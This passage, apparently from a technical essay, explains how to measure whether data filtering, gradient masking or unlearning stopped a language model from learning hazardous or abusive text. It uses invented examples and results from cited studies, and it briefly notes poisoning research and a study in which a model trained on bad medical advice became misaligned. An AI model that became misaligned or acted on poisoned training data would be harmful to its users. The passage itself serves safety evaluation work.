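2. Train a simple classifier on 80% of the documents to tell the two sets apart. Meeus and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, on the counts of words that appeared in at least 5% of the documents.
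3. Measure its AUC on the other 20%, and repeat with different splits.
4. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, look at the most useful words. They often point to the fault, such as a year or a line of boilerplate.

When the adversarial element is a whole subject, masking it would leave little text. The check is still useful for comparing the held-out biology articles with those used in training, which should be indistinguishable if both sets are meant to sample the same distribution.

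An AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the sets match, since a better classifier might separate them. Das and colleagues also found that sets can match on average and still differ in their extremes. In one image-caption set, the members and non-members had been chosen so that a classifier could not easily separate them. Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the members by looking for rare words, while the best method that used a model identified 2.5%, both at a 1% false-alarm rate. Rare words can also distort held-out loss, as "duerme" did.

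The third safeguard is an extra held-out set of harmless text on a closely related subject. For the company, this could be transcripts in which a furious customer gets a polite reply. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used three test sets: biology, the related subjects that the strict filter removed, and general subjects. O'Brien and colleagues similarly scored the biology, virology and medical genetics questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, separately from the rest.

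If the loss on related text rises as much as the adversarial loss, the intervention has probably removed the whole subject. Some rise is normal, though, because biology articles help a model predict medical ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the model trained without labelled biology did worse on related subjects than the unfiltered control. The loss on the third set should therefore be compared with the reference's loss as well as the control's.

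### Overlap between training and test data

Held-out text often repeats text from the training data. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's test documents also occurred in its training documents. The share averaged over 30% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for GitHub, even though the Pile's makers had already removed test documents that duplicated training ones.

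If the held-out abusive transcripts repeat passages from the abusive training transcripts, the control can predict those passages from memory, but the reference can't. An intervention that stopped the model from memorising particular transcripts but still let it learn to be abusive would then score well.

Deleting held-out documents that overlap with the training data changes the kind of document that remains. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the loss method's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. Meeus and colleagues later ran their word-count classifier on sets filtered in this way. For code from GitHub, the AUC was 0.507 with the original random split, 0.679 after light filtering and 0.860 after heavy filtering. The code that survives filtering is unusual, since most ordinary code resembles other code.

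Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random. They give the example of two near-identical documents on a rare subject. If someone splits the collection first, removes duplicates within the training set, and then removes test documents that match a training document, the pair is reduced to one document when both land in training, but both remain when they land in the test set. Removing duplicates before the split leaves one document in either case. If the models are already trained, the company can report the loss on the full held-out set and on its low-overlap part, without treating the low-overlap part as typical.

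Searching for repeated sequences can miss examples that share the relevant fact but almost no wording, such as Duan and colleagues' "Product launch in Q2, 2025" and "Q2 2025 release". Synthetic training data have a related problem, because a generator may have produced thousands of rows by filling in a few templates. A random split will then put every template in both the training and held-out sets, and the control will predict the held-out rows well because it has learned the templates, regardless of what else it has learned.

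A held-out fact can also follow from facts in the training data. Suppose the training data state that a virus belongs to a certain family and that all members of the family spread through the air. The answer to a held-out question about how the virus spreads then follows from these two statements, even if no training sentence gives it directly. If both statements are in the adversarial data, the control has an advantage that comes from these particular facts. If both are in the clean data, even the reference can work out the answer, so the question can't be used to tell whether an intervention prevented learning.

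For these reasons, the split should assign whole groups to one side or the other. A group might be every row generated from one template, every transcript from one call centre, every text by one author, or every statement that bears on one fact. Das and colleagues' word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.914 on excerpts from books, but 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. About a quarter of its apparent performance above chance had come from recognising particular authors or books.

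Transcripts from the same call centre are not independent, so when the data are split by group, the bootstrap used to compute the intervals should draw whole groups at random. Fact-level splits also matter when someone retrains the finished model on some adversarial facts and tests it on others.

### How broad a class the test covers

The choice of held-out documents also determines what the intervention is supposed to have prevented. Suppose the company's abusive training transcripts are all chats about refunds, produced from a few templates. The company could test three increasingly broad claims, with these invented results.

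| Held-out adversarial set | Control | Intervened | Reference | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same templates, new chats about refunds | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| New template: emails about refunds | 2.75 | 3.05 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| New topic: emails about broken routers | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 0.30 |

As expected, the control's learning carried over less to router emails than to refund chats. The intervention prevented most of the learning specific to refund chats but only 30% of the more general learning. A company that tested only on refund chats would report that it had prevented three quarters of the learning, even though the model still learned most of the abusiveness that transfers to new subjects.

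Reporting all three sets prevents that mistake, and it takes little extra work because the models don't need retraining. The broadest set gives the least precise share because its control and reference losses are only 0.20 nats apart. If each loss has a standard error of 0.01, as before, the standard error of the share is about 0.06 instead of 0.016.

Published tests often cover only part of this range. Shilov and colleagues' biology test set consists of new Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't show how their model would do on a textbook or a forum post. O'Brien and colleagues changed the format by training on documents and testing with questions from the WMDP-Bio exam. But they built their list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents that accompany that exam, so their filter may work better on the exam's subjects than on biological threats the exam leaves out.

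Shi and colleagues found a similar drop in a different setting, using classifiers they trained to recognise members of a model's training data from the model's outputs. The best classifier had an average AUC of 0.68 on the kind of text it was trained on and 0.61 on kinds it had not seen.

### Labelling errors

So far the company has known which transcripts are abusive. In practice the labels usually come from a classifier, which misses some abusive transcripts and flags some harmless ones. Its precision is the proportion of flagged documents that are adversarial, and its recall is the proportion of adversarial documents that it flags. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues has a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%. They also say that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data, but O'Brien and colleagues attribute their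 figure of 8.42% to the keyword list alone, without the classifier.

Suppose a classifier with this precision and recall sorts 100,000 documents, 1,000 of which are hazardous. It flags 980 hazardous documents and 1,247 harmless ones, and misses 20 hazardous ones. A clean set drawn from the unflagged documents would contain about one hazardous document in 5,000. An adversarial set drawn from the flagged documents would be 56% harmless.

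Harmless documents in the adversarial set have the same effect as the polite halves of the transcripts. If 56% of the company's abusive set were polite transcripts of similar length, the loss would be 0.36 nats above the control's for the intervened model and 0.34 nats above it for the reference, so the share would be 1.07 instead of 0.75.

Conversely, abusive examples in the clean set make a good intervention look harmful. If 5% of the clean set is abusive, an intervention that raises the loss on abusive data by 0.60 nats and leaves the loss on clean data unchanged will appear to raise the clean loss by 0.03 nats. That is as large as the differences in ordinary loss that Glarou and Jaggi found between their filtered and unfiltered models.

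Unlike errors in the test labels, errors in the training labels are a problem that a method has to cope with in real use. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues deliberately added errors to the training labels but not the test labels. This let them see that filtering got worse quickly when it missed even a few Spanish stories.

Their Wikipedia experiment couldn't separate the two as well, because the same topic classifier labelled both the training and the test articles. The biology test set contains only articles the classifier labelled as biology. The biology inside articles about medicine or rivers, which reached the models without a label, counts as part of another subject. In general, when one classifier labels everything, the adversarial documents it misses go into the clean training data and never into the adversarial test set, so the test leaves out the adversarial text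 the model was most likely to learn.

The test set therefore needs better labels than the training set, ideally from people who read the documents without seeing the classifier's labels. They should also read some unflagged documents. A small random sample won't be enough if errors are rare, because finding no hazardous documents among 300 only shows, with 95% confidence, that they make up less than about 1% of unflagged documents. It is more efficient to read mostly the unflagged documents that the classifier scored as most likely to be hazardous, plus a random sample of the rest, and to weight the two groups by their true sizes when estimating the error rate. Any missed documents they find can form a separate, small adversarial test set.

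## Putting losses on a common scale

The company's share of learning prevented was 0.75, but this does not necessarily mean that the model learned a quarter of what it could have learned from the abusive transcripts. To check, the company could train a few more ordinary models on all the polite transcripts and varying amounts of the abusive ones. Here are some invented results.

| Abusive tokens in training | Adversarial loss |
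|---|---|
| None (clean-only reference) | 3.20 |
| 0.1 million | 3.08 |
| 0.5 million | 2.98 |
| 2 million | 2.75 |
| 10 million (control) | 2.40 |

An ordinary model would reach the intervened model's loss of 3.00 after training on about 0.4 million abusive tokens, or 4% of the total. So the intervention prevented 75% of the learning measured in nats, and about 96% measured by training data. The two figures differ because the first examples of a new kind of text usually lower the loss much faster than later ones.

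### Why equal differences are not equal amounts of learning

When the loss falls by one nat, the model typically gives the correct token 2.7 times as much probability as before, whatever the starting loss. But the training needed for that drop varies greatly with the starting loss. Shilov and colleagues point out that going from 10 nats to 9 takes far less data and computing power than going from 3 to 2.

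A model that starts training at a loss of about 10.8 nats can get well below 10 just by learning that commas and the word "the" are common. By 3 nats, it has already learned this and most of the grammar. The thousands of patterns and facts it still has to learn are rarer, and each helps with only a few tokens.

A very high adversarial loss can be easy to undo. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, which scrambles a finished model's representation of a topic, and got a loss of 10.73 on medical text. That was three times the loss of a model trained with the medical tokens filtered out, and close to the 11.5 nats expected from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Yet when they fine-tuned the RMU model on medical text, its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, while the losses of the filtered models fell gradually.

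### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, which split the Spanish stories in the bilingual experiment into 1.54 times as many tokens as the English ones. Suppose a story takes 200 tokens in English and 308 in Spanish, and a model's total loss on it is 300 nats in either language. Its loss is then 1.50 nats per token in English and 0.97 in Spanish. The Spanish figure is lower only because the tokenizer split the story into more tokens, so it doesn't show that the model is better at Spanish.

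The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. An unaccented letter takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2)

*Parameter Golf* (2026) describes the baseline model in a contest to build compact language models. The model had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, averaging about 2.4 bytes each, and scored 1.2244 bits per byte. Its loss was therefore 1.2244 × 0.693 × 2.4, or about 2.04 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 8,192, tokens average about 3.7 bytes, so a model with the same score would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token. Anyone comparing the two models by loss per token would wrongly prefer the first. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

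If all the models have the same tokenizer, converting to bits per byte doesn't change the share of learning prevented, because it multiplies every loss on the adversarial set by the same number, which cancels. But it can change the ratio of the rise in adversarial loss to the rise in clean loss. The company's intervention raised adversarial loss by 0.60 nats per token and clean loss by 0.18, a ratio of 3.3. If abusive transcripts have 3.2 bytes per token, because of their slang and misspellings, and polite ones have 4.0, the rises are 0.27 and 0.065 bits per byte, a ratio of 4.2.

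Bits per byte is still an imperfect unit for comparing languages, because an accented letter takes two bytes and a translation may be longer than the original. When the two test sets are translations of each other, as in the bilingual experiment, total nats per story is a better measure.

Papers also disagree about whether bits per byte is a fair measure for comparing models with different tokenizers. *Objective vs. Search* calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree, and test the claim on untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, such a model scores log₂ V bits per token, and multiplying this by the number of tokens per byte gives its bits per byte. A larger vocabulary raises bits per token and lowers tokens per byte, but the two changes don't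 cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

Subtracting each model's untrained score corrects for different starting scores, but it can give different results for two models that assign every text the same probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure avoids both problems while giving the best score only to a model that matches the true distribution of text. An experimenter can avoid the issue by using one tokenizer for the control, the intervened model and the reference.

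### What the average leaves out

If a model has a loss of 2 nats on 95 tokens and 20 nats on the other 5, its average loss is (95 × 2 + 5 × 20)/100, or 2.9 nats, but its median is 2. If a control has a loss of 2 nats on every token, the intervention has raised the average by 0.9 nats without changing the loss on 95% of the tokens.

A loss of 20 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about two in a billion. A failure to learn can't by itself explain a loss this high, since giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8. A simple check is to cap each token's loss at 10.8 and recompute the average, which here falls from 2.9 to 2.44. More than half of the apparent effect came from predictions that were worse than uniform guessing.

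Relying on the median instead would be a mistake, because missing knowledge can also affect only a few tokens. The invented losses below are for a biology article with 90 ordinary tokens and 10 technical ones.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Technical tokens | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Clean-only reference | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Intervened | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

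The reference predicts the technical terms poorly, but its median loss is the same as the control's. The intervened model has the same mean loss as the reference, which gives a share of 1, but it predicts the terms almost as well as the control and is worse at ordinary words. Only separate losses for technical terms and ordinary words show this difference.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, suggests a way to get such losses without labelling tokens by hand. For each item in the vocabulary, the experimenter averages the log-probability the model assigned to it over all its occurrences in the test set. This keeps frequent words from dominating the results, and the experimenter can list the items whose averages changed most. An intervention against biology would be more convincing if it mainly changed the averages for "enzyme" and "larva" than if it mainly changed the average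 for "however".

Shilov and colleagues plotted the distribution of losses over individual tokens in their biology test set. Masking moved tokens towards moderately higher losses than filtering did, with no surge of extreme values. This is good evidence that a handful of very hard tokens did not produce the result, since they would have added a long tail on the right and left most of the distribution where it was. However, the researchers had already adjusted the models' outputs to remove extreme losses, so the plot can't show how many there were before. It also doesn't separate technical tokens from ordinary ones, so a model that had become slightly worse at everything could produce a similar shift.

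Losses on exam answers can also mislead because they can rise without the model getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into two parts, one for the probability of giving any listed answer and one for the probability of choosing the correct answer among them. Suppose a control gives the correct answer a probability of 0.04 and each of three wrong answers 0.01. The loss is −ln 0.04, or 3.22 nats, of which the first part is −ln 0.07 = 2.66 and the second is −ln(0.04/0.07) = 0.56. If an intervention makes all four answers ten times less likely, the loss rises by 2.30 nats, but the correct answer is still four times as likely as each wrong one.

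In 49 trained models that differed in their tokenizers, most of the variation in loss on such answers came from the first component, which has no effect on accuracy. This may or may not be true of models that differ in a training intervention. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, measured their large effects as losses on correct medical answers, so scoring the wrong answers too would be worthwhile.

### Logit calibration

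Methods that delete part of a network are especially likely to produce near-zero probabilities. In selective gradient masking, the part of the network that will be kept learns from labelled English stories while the part reserved for Spanish is switched off. Purely Spanish words almost never appear in these stories, so the kept part probably learns to give them very low scores. The reserved part can learn to offset those scores when the text is Spanish. Deleting it removes that correction, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities may be worse than random.

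Their remedy is to fit a small correction after training. A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Calibration adds a constant c to each item's logit z:

p(item i) = exp(z_i + c_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c_j)

There is one constant for each of the 50,257 items in the model's vocabulary, and they stay the same whatever the context. The rest of the model doesn't change. The researchers chose the constants that minimise

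adversarial loss + 100 × clean loss

For example, Model B gave the word "duerme" a probability of one in a million after "El perro", for a loss of 13.8 nats. Adding 8 to its logit multiplies its odds by about 3,000, so its probability becomes 0.003 and its loss falls to 5.8. The same constant makes "duerme" more likely in English stories too, but a rise from one in a billion to three in a million barely increases the clean loss. The increase may be noticeable for tokens that both languages use. With the weight of 100, a change that raises the clean loss by 0.01 nats is worthwhile only if it lowers the adversarial loss by more than 1 nat.

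These constants can correct how often the model predicts a word overall, but they can't give it the information that "duerme" is likelier after "El perro" than after "La mesa" ("The table"). Loss that remains after calibration is therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

The correction can change the result substantially. Suppose the company tries a method that deletes part of its network, and it calibrates all three trained models. The adversarial losses in this example are invented.

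| Model | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Intervened | 4.40 | 2.95 |
| Clean-only reference | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| Share prevented | 2.50 | 0.79 |

Before calibration, the intervened model seems to have learned much less about abusive transcripts than a model that was never trained on any, but the calibrated losses show that it did learn some of the material.

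A drawback of calibration is that it uses the adversarial data. Shilov and colleagues fitted the constants with full access to the Spanish text, even for filtered models that had never trained on it. A calibrated reference has therefore learned which words are common in the adversarial class, so it is no longer an exact baseline for a model that never learned the class. In the company's table, this lowers its loss by 0.10. If an intervention only prevented the model from learning those word frequencies, calibration could hide the whole effect.

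Calibration can also hide how the model will behave in use. If a company deploys the model without the constants, it gets the uncalibrated probabilities, and the model may hardly ever write the suppressed words. But anyone who has the parameters and some adversarial text can easily fit the same constants. It makes sense to report both losses, because the uncalibrated loss is more relevant to the model as deployed and the calibrated loss is more relevant to what someone could easily recover from it. It also makes sense to fit the constants on documents outside the test set.

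### Exposure equivalents and leakage

The table of ordinary models at the start of this section gives one way to make a loss easier to interpret. The company can convert the intervened model's loss of 3.00 into the number of abusive tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Shilov and colleagues define **leakage** as this number divided by the number of unlabelled adversarial tokens the intervened model saw.

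To find it for the company's original intervention:

1. Train several ordinary models on the same clean data, each with a different amount of adversarial data.
2. Find the two whose adversarial losses are just above and just below the intervened model's. Here they are 3.08, with 0.1 million tokens, and 2.98, with 0.5 million.
3. Interpolate along a straight line. The loss of 3.00 is 0.08/0.10 of the way from the first to the second, which gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42 million tokens.
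4. Divide by the unlabelled adversarial tokens. If the labelling missed 2 million of the 10 million abusive tokens, leakage is 0.42/2, or 0.21.

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it removes the labelled tokens and trains normally on the rest. With the company's intervention, the model learned about a fifth as much as it would have with a filter using the same labels.

Straight-line interpolation tends to overstate leakage, because the true curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives 0.36 million tokens instead of 0.42 million. The difference is small here but would be large if the two neighbouring models had seen 0.1 million and 10 million tokens. Training models on closely spaced amounts of data is therefore worthwhile.

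In the bilingual experiment, with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. The model had 64 million parameters, and at that size leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which were tested down to 8 million parameters, and it fell as model size increased.

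They used uncalibrated losses for these measurements to have fewer settings to choose at each model size. This could make leakage look too low, because only the masked models had lost part of their network, so only they, and not the ordinary models they were compared with, would have had near-zero probabilities from the deletion. For example, the company's second method has an uncalibrated loss of 4.40, which is above even the reference's. No amount of abusive text would match it, so leakage would seem to be zero, although the calibrated loss shows that the model did learn something.

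Leakage fell as the models got larger, which is encouraging, but the sizes covered only an eightfold range and other things changed too. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The reserved part always had 64 hidden units per block, which was an eighth of the total in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. We can't tell from these runs which of the changes lowered the leakage, or whether it would keep falling in models thousands of times larger.

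Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that the model learned little in absolute terms. Nearly a million tokens is a lot of text if the dangerous part of a subject fits on a few pages. Shilov and colleagues cite poisoning research which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

### Compute equivalents

A loss can also be converted into computing power, by asking how much less of it an ordinary training run would need to end up with the same adversarial loss. Shilov and colleagues trained four models on unfiltered Wikipedia, with 34 to 254 million parameters. They estimated each run's compute C, the number of arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Then they fitted a curve to the losses on each test set:

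loss = a · C^(−b)

The constant a sets the overall level of the loss, and b sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. If the control has loss L_control and another model has loss L, rearranging the formula gives

equivalent compute / control's compute = (L_control / L)^(1/b)

If b is 0.05, for example, a loss 2% higher than the control's corresponds to (1/1.02)^20, or about 0.67, of the control's compute, so the compute penalty is 33%. With the same b, reducing loss by one nat requires a larger multiple of compute at lower losses. Going from 10 nats to 9 takes about 8 times the compute, while going from 3 to 2 takes about 3,300 times.

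The penalty is sensitive to b. The same 2% difference in loss gives a penalty of 39% if b is 0.04 and 28% if b is 0.06. Since b comes from a curve fitted to only four models, a penalty should be reported with an interval that includes the uncertainty of the fit.

For biology, the three methods had these penalties. The last column converts each penalty into a ratio.

| Method | Compute penalty on biology | Control's compute ÷ equivalent compute |
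|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 20 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 25 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 100 |

Percentages close to 100 look more alike than they are. Going from 95% to 99% means a fivefold drop in equivalent compute. Rounding matters too, since 99% could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which corresponds to compute ratios from 67 to 200.

The 1% figure for masking also depends on extrapolation. Based on the training settings that Shilov and colleagues list, the smallest of their four models used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so no measured loss supports the curve at 1%. The figures for the filters, 4% and 5%, lie between the two smallest models.

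The curve must eventually fail in that direction, because the formula's loss grows without limit as compute approaches zero, while a real model starts at about 10.8 nats. Near that ceiling, a difference in loss that a few training steps would erase can correspond to a large ratio of compute under the formula. A model with a loss above the ceiling has no compute equivalent, because even an untrained ordinary model has a lower loss.

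Unlike the exposure equivalents in the leakage measurement, compute equivalents don't hold the clean training text constant. The ordinary model with 1% of the compute would be about a tenth the size of the control and would train on about a tenth as much text of every kind. It would match the masked model on biology but would be much worse at everything else. Converting the clean loss as well shows, in the same unit, how much the intervention hurt performance on clean data.

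Rathi and Radford report the ratio instead of the percentage, which makes large effects easier to distinguish. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical loss as cutting an unfiltered model's compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. As percentages, these would be 99.99% and 97%. Both ratios grew with model size, so a ratio measured at one size should not be quoted for another.

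They interpolated between neighbouring unfiltered models on logarithmic scales instead of fitting a single curve, which avoids assuming that one value of b holds throughout. But the larger ratio still seems to need extrapolation. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with training text increased in proportion, so the largest used roughly 890 times the compute of the smallest. When a loss is higher than that of the smallest ordinary model, the measurements support only a lower bound, which is a ratio of about 890 for token removal and a penalty of about 98% for masking on biology.

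## Separating prevented learning from a weaker model

The company could get a high adversarial loss with no intervention by training the control badly. If it stopped training the control early, when clean loss had fallen only to 2.70 nats, the adversarial loss might be 2.62 instead of 2.40. The formula for the share of learning prevented would then give 0.22/0.80, or 0.28, although nothing had specifically kept the model from learning abuse. The starting model, which never trained on the transcripts, has a share of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19.

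Any intervention that slows or damages learning in general will also appear to have specifically prevented the model from learning abuse. This is probably true of the company's own intervention, which raised clean loss by 0.18 nats. Converting the adversarial loss into training tokens or compute doesn't fix the problem, because a weak model predicts abuse as poorly as a model that saw less of it.

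### Subtracting the change in clean loss

The simplest correction is to subtract each model's rise in clean loss from its rise in adversarial loss. If Δ is a model's loss minus the control's,

corrected share = [Δ_adv(intervened) − Δ_clean(intervened)] / [Δ_adv(reference) − Δ_clean(reference)]

For the company, this is (0.60 − 0.18) / (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51. The denominator includes the extra 0.02 because the reference is better than the control at polite transcripts.

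The numerator is useful even without a reference model. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the part of their model meant to hold virology, the loss on hazardous biology rose by 0.25 nats less than the loss on ordinary text. After the repair training and the brief attempt to reteach virology, the loss on hazardous biology had risen by 0.15 nats more than the loss on ordinary text.

Subtraction assumes that damage that raises loss by one nat on clean text also raises it by one nat on adversarial text. If it raises loss on adversarial text by k nats instead, the company's corrected share is (0.60 − 0.18k) / (0.80 + 0.02k).

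| k | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.07 |

There is no particular reason for k to be 1. The result also depends on the unit. The abusive transcripts have 3.2 bytes per token and the polite ones have 4.0, so the same subtraction in bits per byte gives 0.56.

Models in which no learning was prevented are a good test of the correction, because their share of prevented learning should be 0. Subtraction gives 0.05 for the control stopped at a clean loss of 2.70, but 0.63 for the starting model. Over the control's whole training run, adversarial loss fell by 0.95 nats and clean loss by 0.43, so subtracting the clean-loss difference one for one removes less than half of the adversarial-loss difference.

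### How one loss predicts another

To choose k, the company needs to know how adversarial loss normally changes as clean loss falls. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied this relationship in 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained 88 models on each of six collections of text or code and measured their losses on the other collections too. For models trained on the same collection, one loss predicted another through a curve called a shifted power law:

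L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Here L₀ is the loss on the kind of text the models trained on, and L₁ is the loss on another kind. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values these losses could reach with unlimited training data of that kind and unlimited model size. K and κ are constants fitted to the results.

The slope of this curve is the k that subtraction needs:

k = K · κ · (L₀ − E₀)^(κ − 1)

If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line and k equals K everywhere, so subtraction is correct only if K is also 1. If κ is 2, halving the distance between L₀ and its floor also halves k, so the right correction depends on how far training has gone.

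Many of the curves that Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted were close to straight. The clearest exceptions came from models trained on text with little or no code and tested on code. As these models got better at English, each further improvement helped less with code. The curves for correct answers to exam questions often bent the other way. The fits were noisier at high losses, and the researchers suspect that poor estimates of the loss floors explain many of the failures.

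*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find what moves a model onto a different curve. The training data mattered most. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost none.

Three of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, are good examples of this. None of them trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba has a quite different architecture. The losses below are in nats per token.

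| Architecture | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Llama | C4, a collection of web pages | 3.29 | 4.05 |

All three models are about equally good at predicting educational web pages. The two that trained on the Pile have the same loss on it, despite their different architectures, while the third model's loss is 1.30 nats higher. By the same logic, a control that merely trained less should stay on the control's usual curve, and a model that never learned the adversarial data should fall on a different one.

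Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had already turned this idea into a measure for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a test with unfamiliar images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is ten points better on the standard test but only one point better on the unfamiliar images. To separate robustness from standard accuracy, they fitted a line to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the unfamiliar images from accuracy on the standard test. They call a model's distance above this line its **effective robustness**.

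*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such lines hold more generally, using over 3,000 trained models. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a common image test, predicted accuracy on a newly collected version almost perfectly. Training for longer, using more of the training data or changing the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it. This result is the best support for using the control's own checkpoints to show what a weaker control looks like.

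The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy on hospitals represented in the training data, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. Before relying on a curve, the company should plot several control runs with different seeds and check that they fall close together.

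How the test set was chosen also matters. Taori and colleagues examined photographs selected because one model had misclassified them. Models less accurate than that one scored close to chance on these photographs, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models, so the line had a sharp bend. If the company picked abusive transcripts that an existing model predicted badly, its curve might bend in the same way.

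The choice of clean set is also not obvious when the models trained on different data. A set that resembles the training data of only some of the models would be unfair. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on two image collections, ImageNet and YFCC, and plots their accuracy on unfamiliar images against their accuracy on each collection. The company's models all trained on the same polite transcripts, so new transcripts of that kind are a fair choice.

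### Trade-off curves

The company can estimate its own curves by measuring both losses at intervals during training. The invented results below compare the control and the reference at equal clean loss.

| Clean loss | Control's adversarial loss | Reference's adversarial loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 (starting model) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 0 |
| 2.80 | 2.86 | 3.40 | 0.54 |
| 2.70 | 2.62 | 3.38 | 0.76 |
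| 2.60 | 2.47 | 3.30 | 0.83 |
| 2.52 | 2.40 | 3.22 | 0.82 |

The reference's adversarial loss rises slightly at first, as the model learns to expect polite replies. It then falls as the model learns about products and complaints that appear in both kinds of transcript.

The intervened model finished with a clean loss of 2.70 and an adversarial loss of 3.00, well above the control's curve and well below the reference's. A control that had only trained less would be on the control's curve. If the company plots the intervened model's earlier checkpoints, it can see whether this gap existed throughout training or appeared only at the end.

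Shilov and colleagues used such curves to check whether selective gradient masking had just produced a worse model. In the Spanish experiment, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model finished with about the same English loss as the imperfectly filtered model had 80% of the way through training. But at every level of English loss, its Spanish loss was higher than the imperfectly filtered model's and close to the perfectly filtered model's, so undertraining can't explain its advantage over the imperfect filter.

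They also compared masking with filtering over a wide range of labelling errors. The masked model had a higher Spanish loss whenever the filter missed some of the Spanish, but in most cases its English loss was higher too. They give only the differences between final losses for these comparisons, so in some of them the masked model's higher Spanish loss could be partly due to its being a weaker model overall.

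When Shilov and colleagues applied the original version of gradient routing in the Wikipedia experiment, the model finished with a higher biology loss than the weak-filter model, but largely because it was weaker overall. Its curve was close to the weak filter's, and its final biology and general losses were only about where the weak filter's had been a fifth of the way through training. A developer could have got much the same result with far less training by using the weak filter and stopping early.

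Two looser versions of masking let biology articles change some of the parameters that stay in the model. Their final general losses were lower than that of full masking, but at any given general loss, they had lower biology losses than full masking or either filter. Choosing between methods by final general loss alone would have favoured these versions, even though they were worse at keeping biology out.

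The points on a curve can also come from models of different sizes or from different strengths of the same intervention. Rathi and Radford plotted series of finished models of increasing size, which avoids comparing finished models with unfinished ones. At equal loss on medical text, filtering individual tokens gave a lower loss on other text than filtering whole documents.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention and measured behaviour instead of loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop it from becoming misaligned on other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The methods with the best trade-offs included a penalty for departing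 from the original model's predictions on the good examples. Comparing methods at only one strength can mislead, because a good method may look worse than a poor one that was applied more strongly.

### Matched checkpoints

A matched checkpoint turns the curves into a single corrected share. Let c be the intervened model's clean loss. The company finds the points at which the control and the reference had this same clean loss, and uses their adversarial losses from those points:

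matched share = [L_adv(intervened) − L_adv(control at c)] / [L_adv(reference at c) − L_adv(control at c)]

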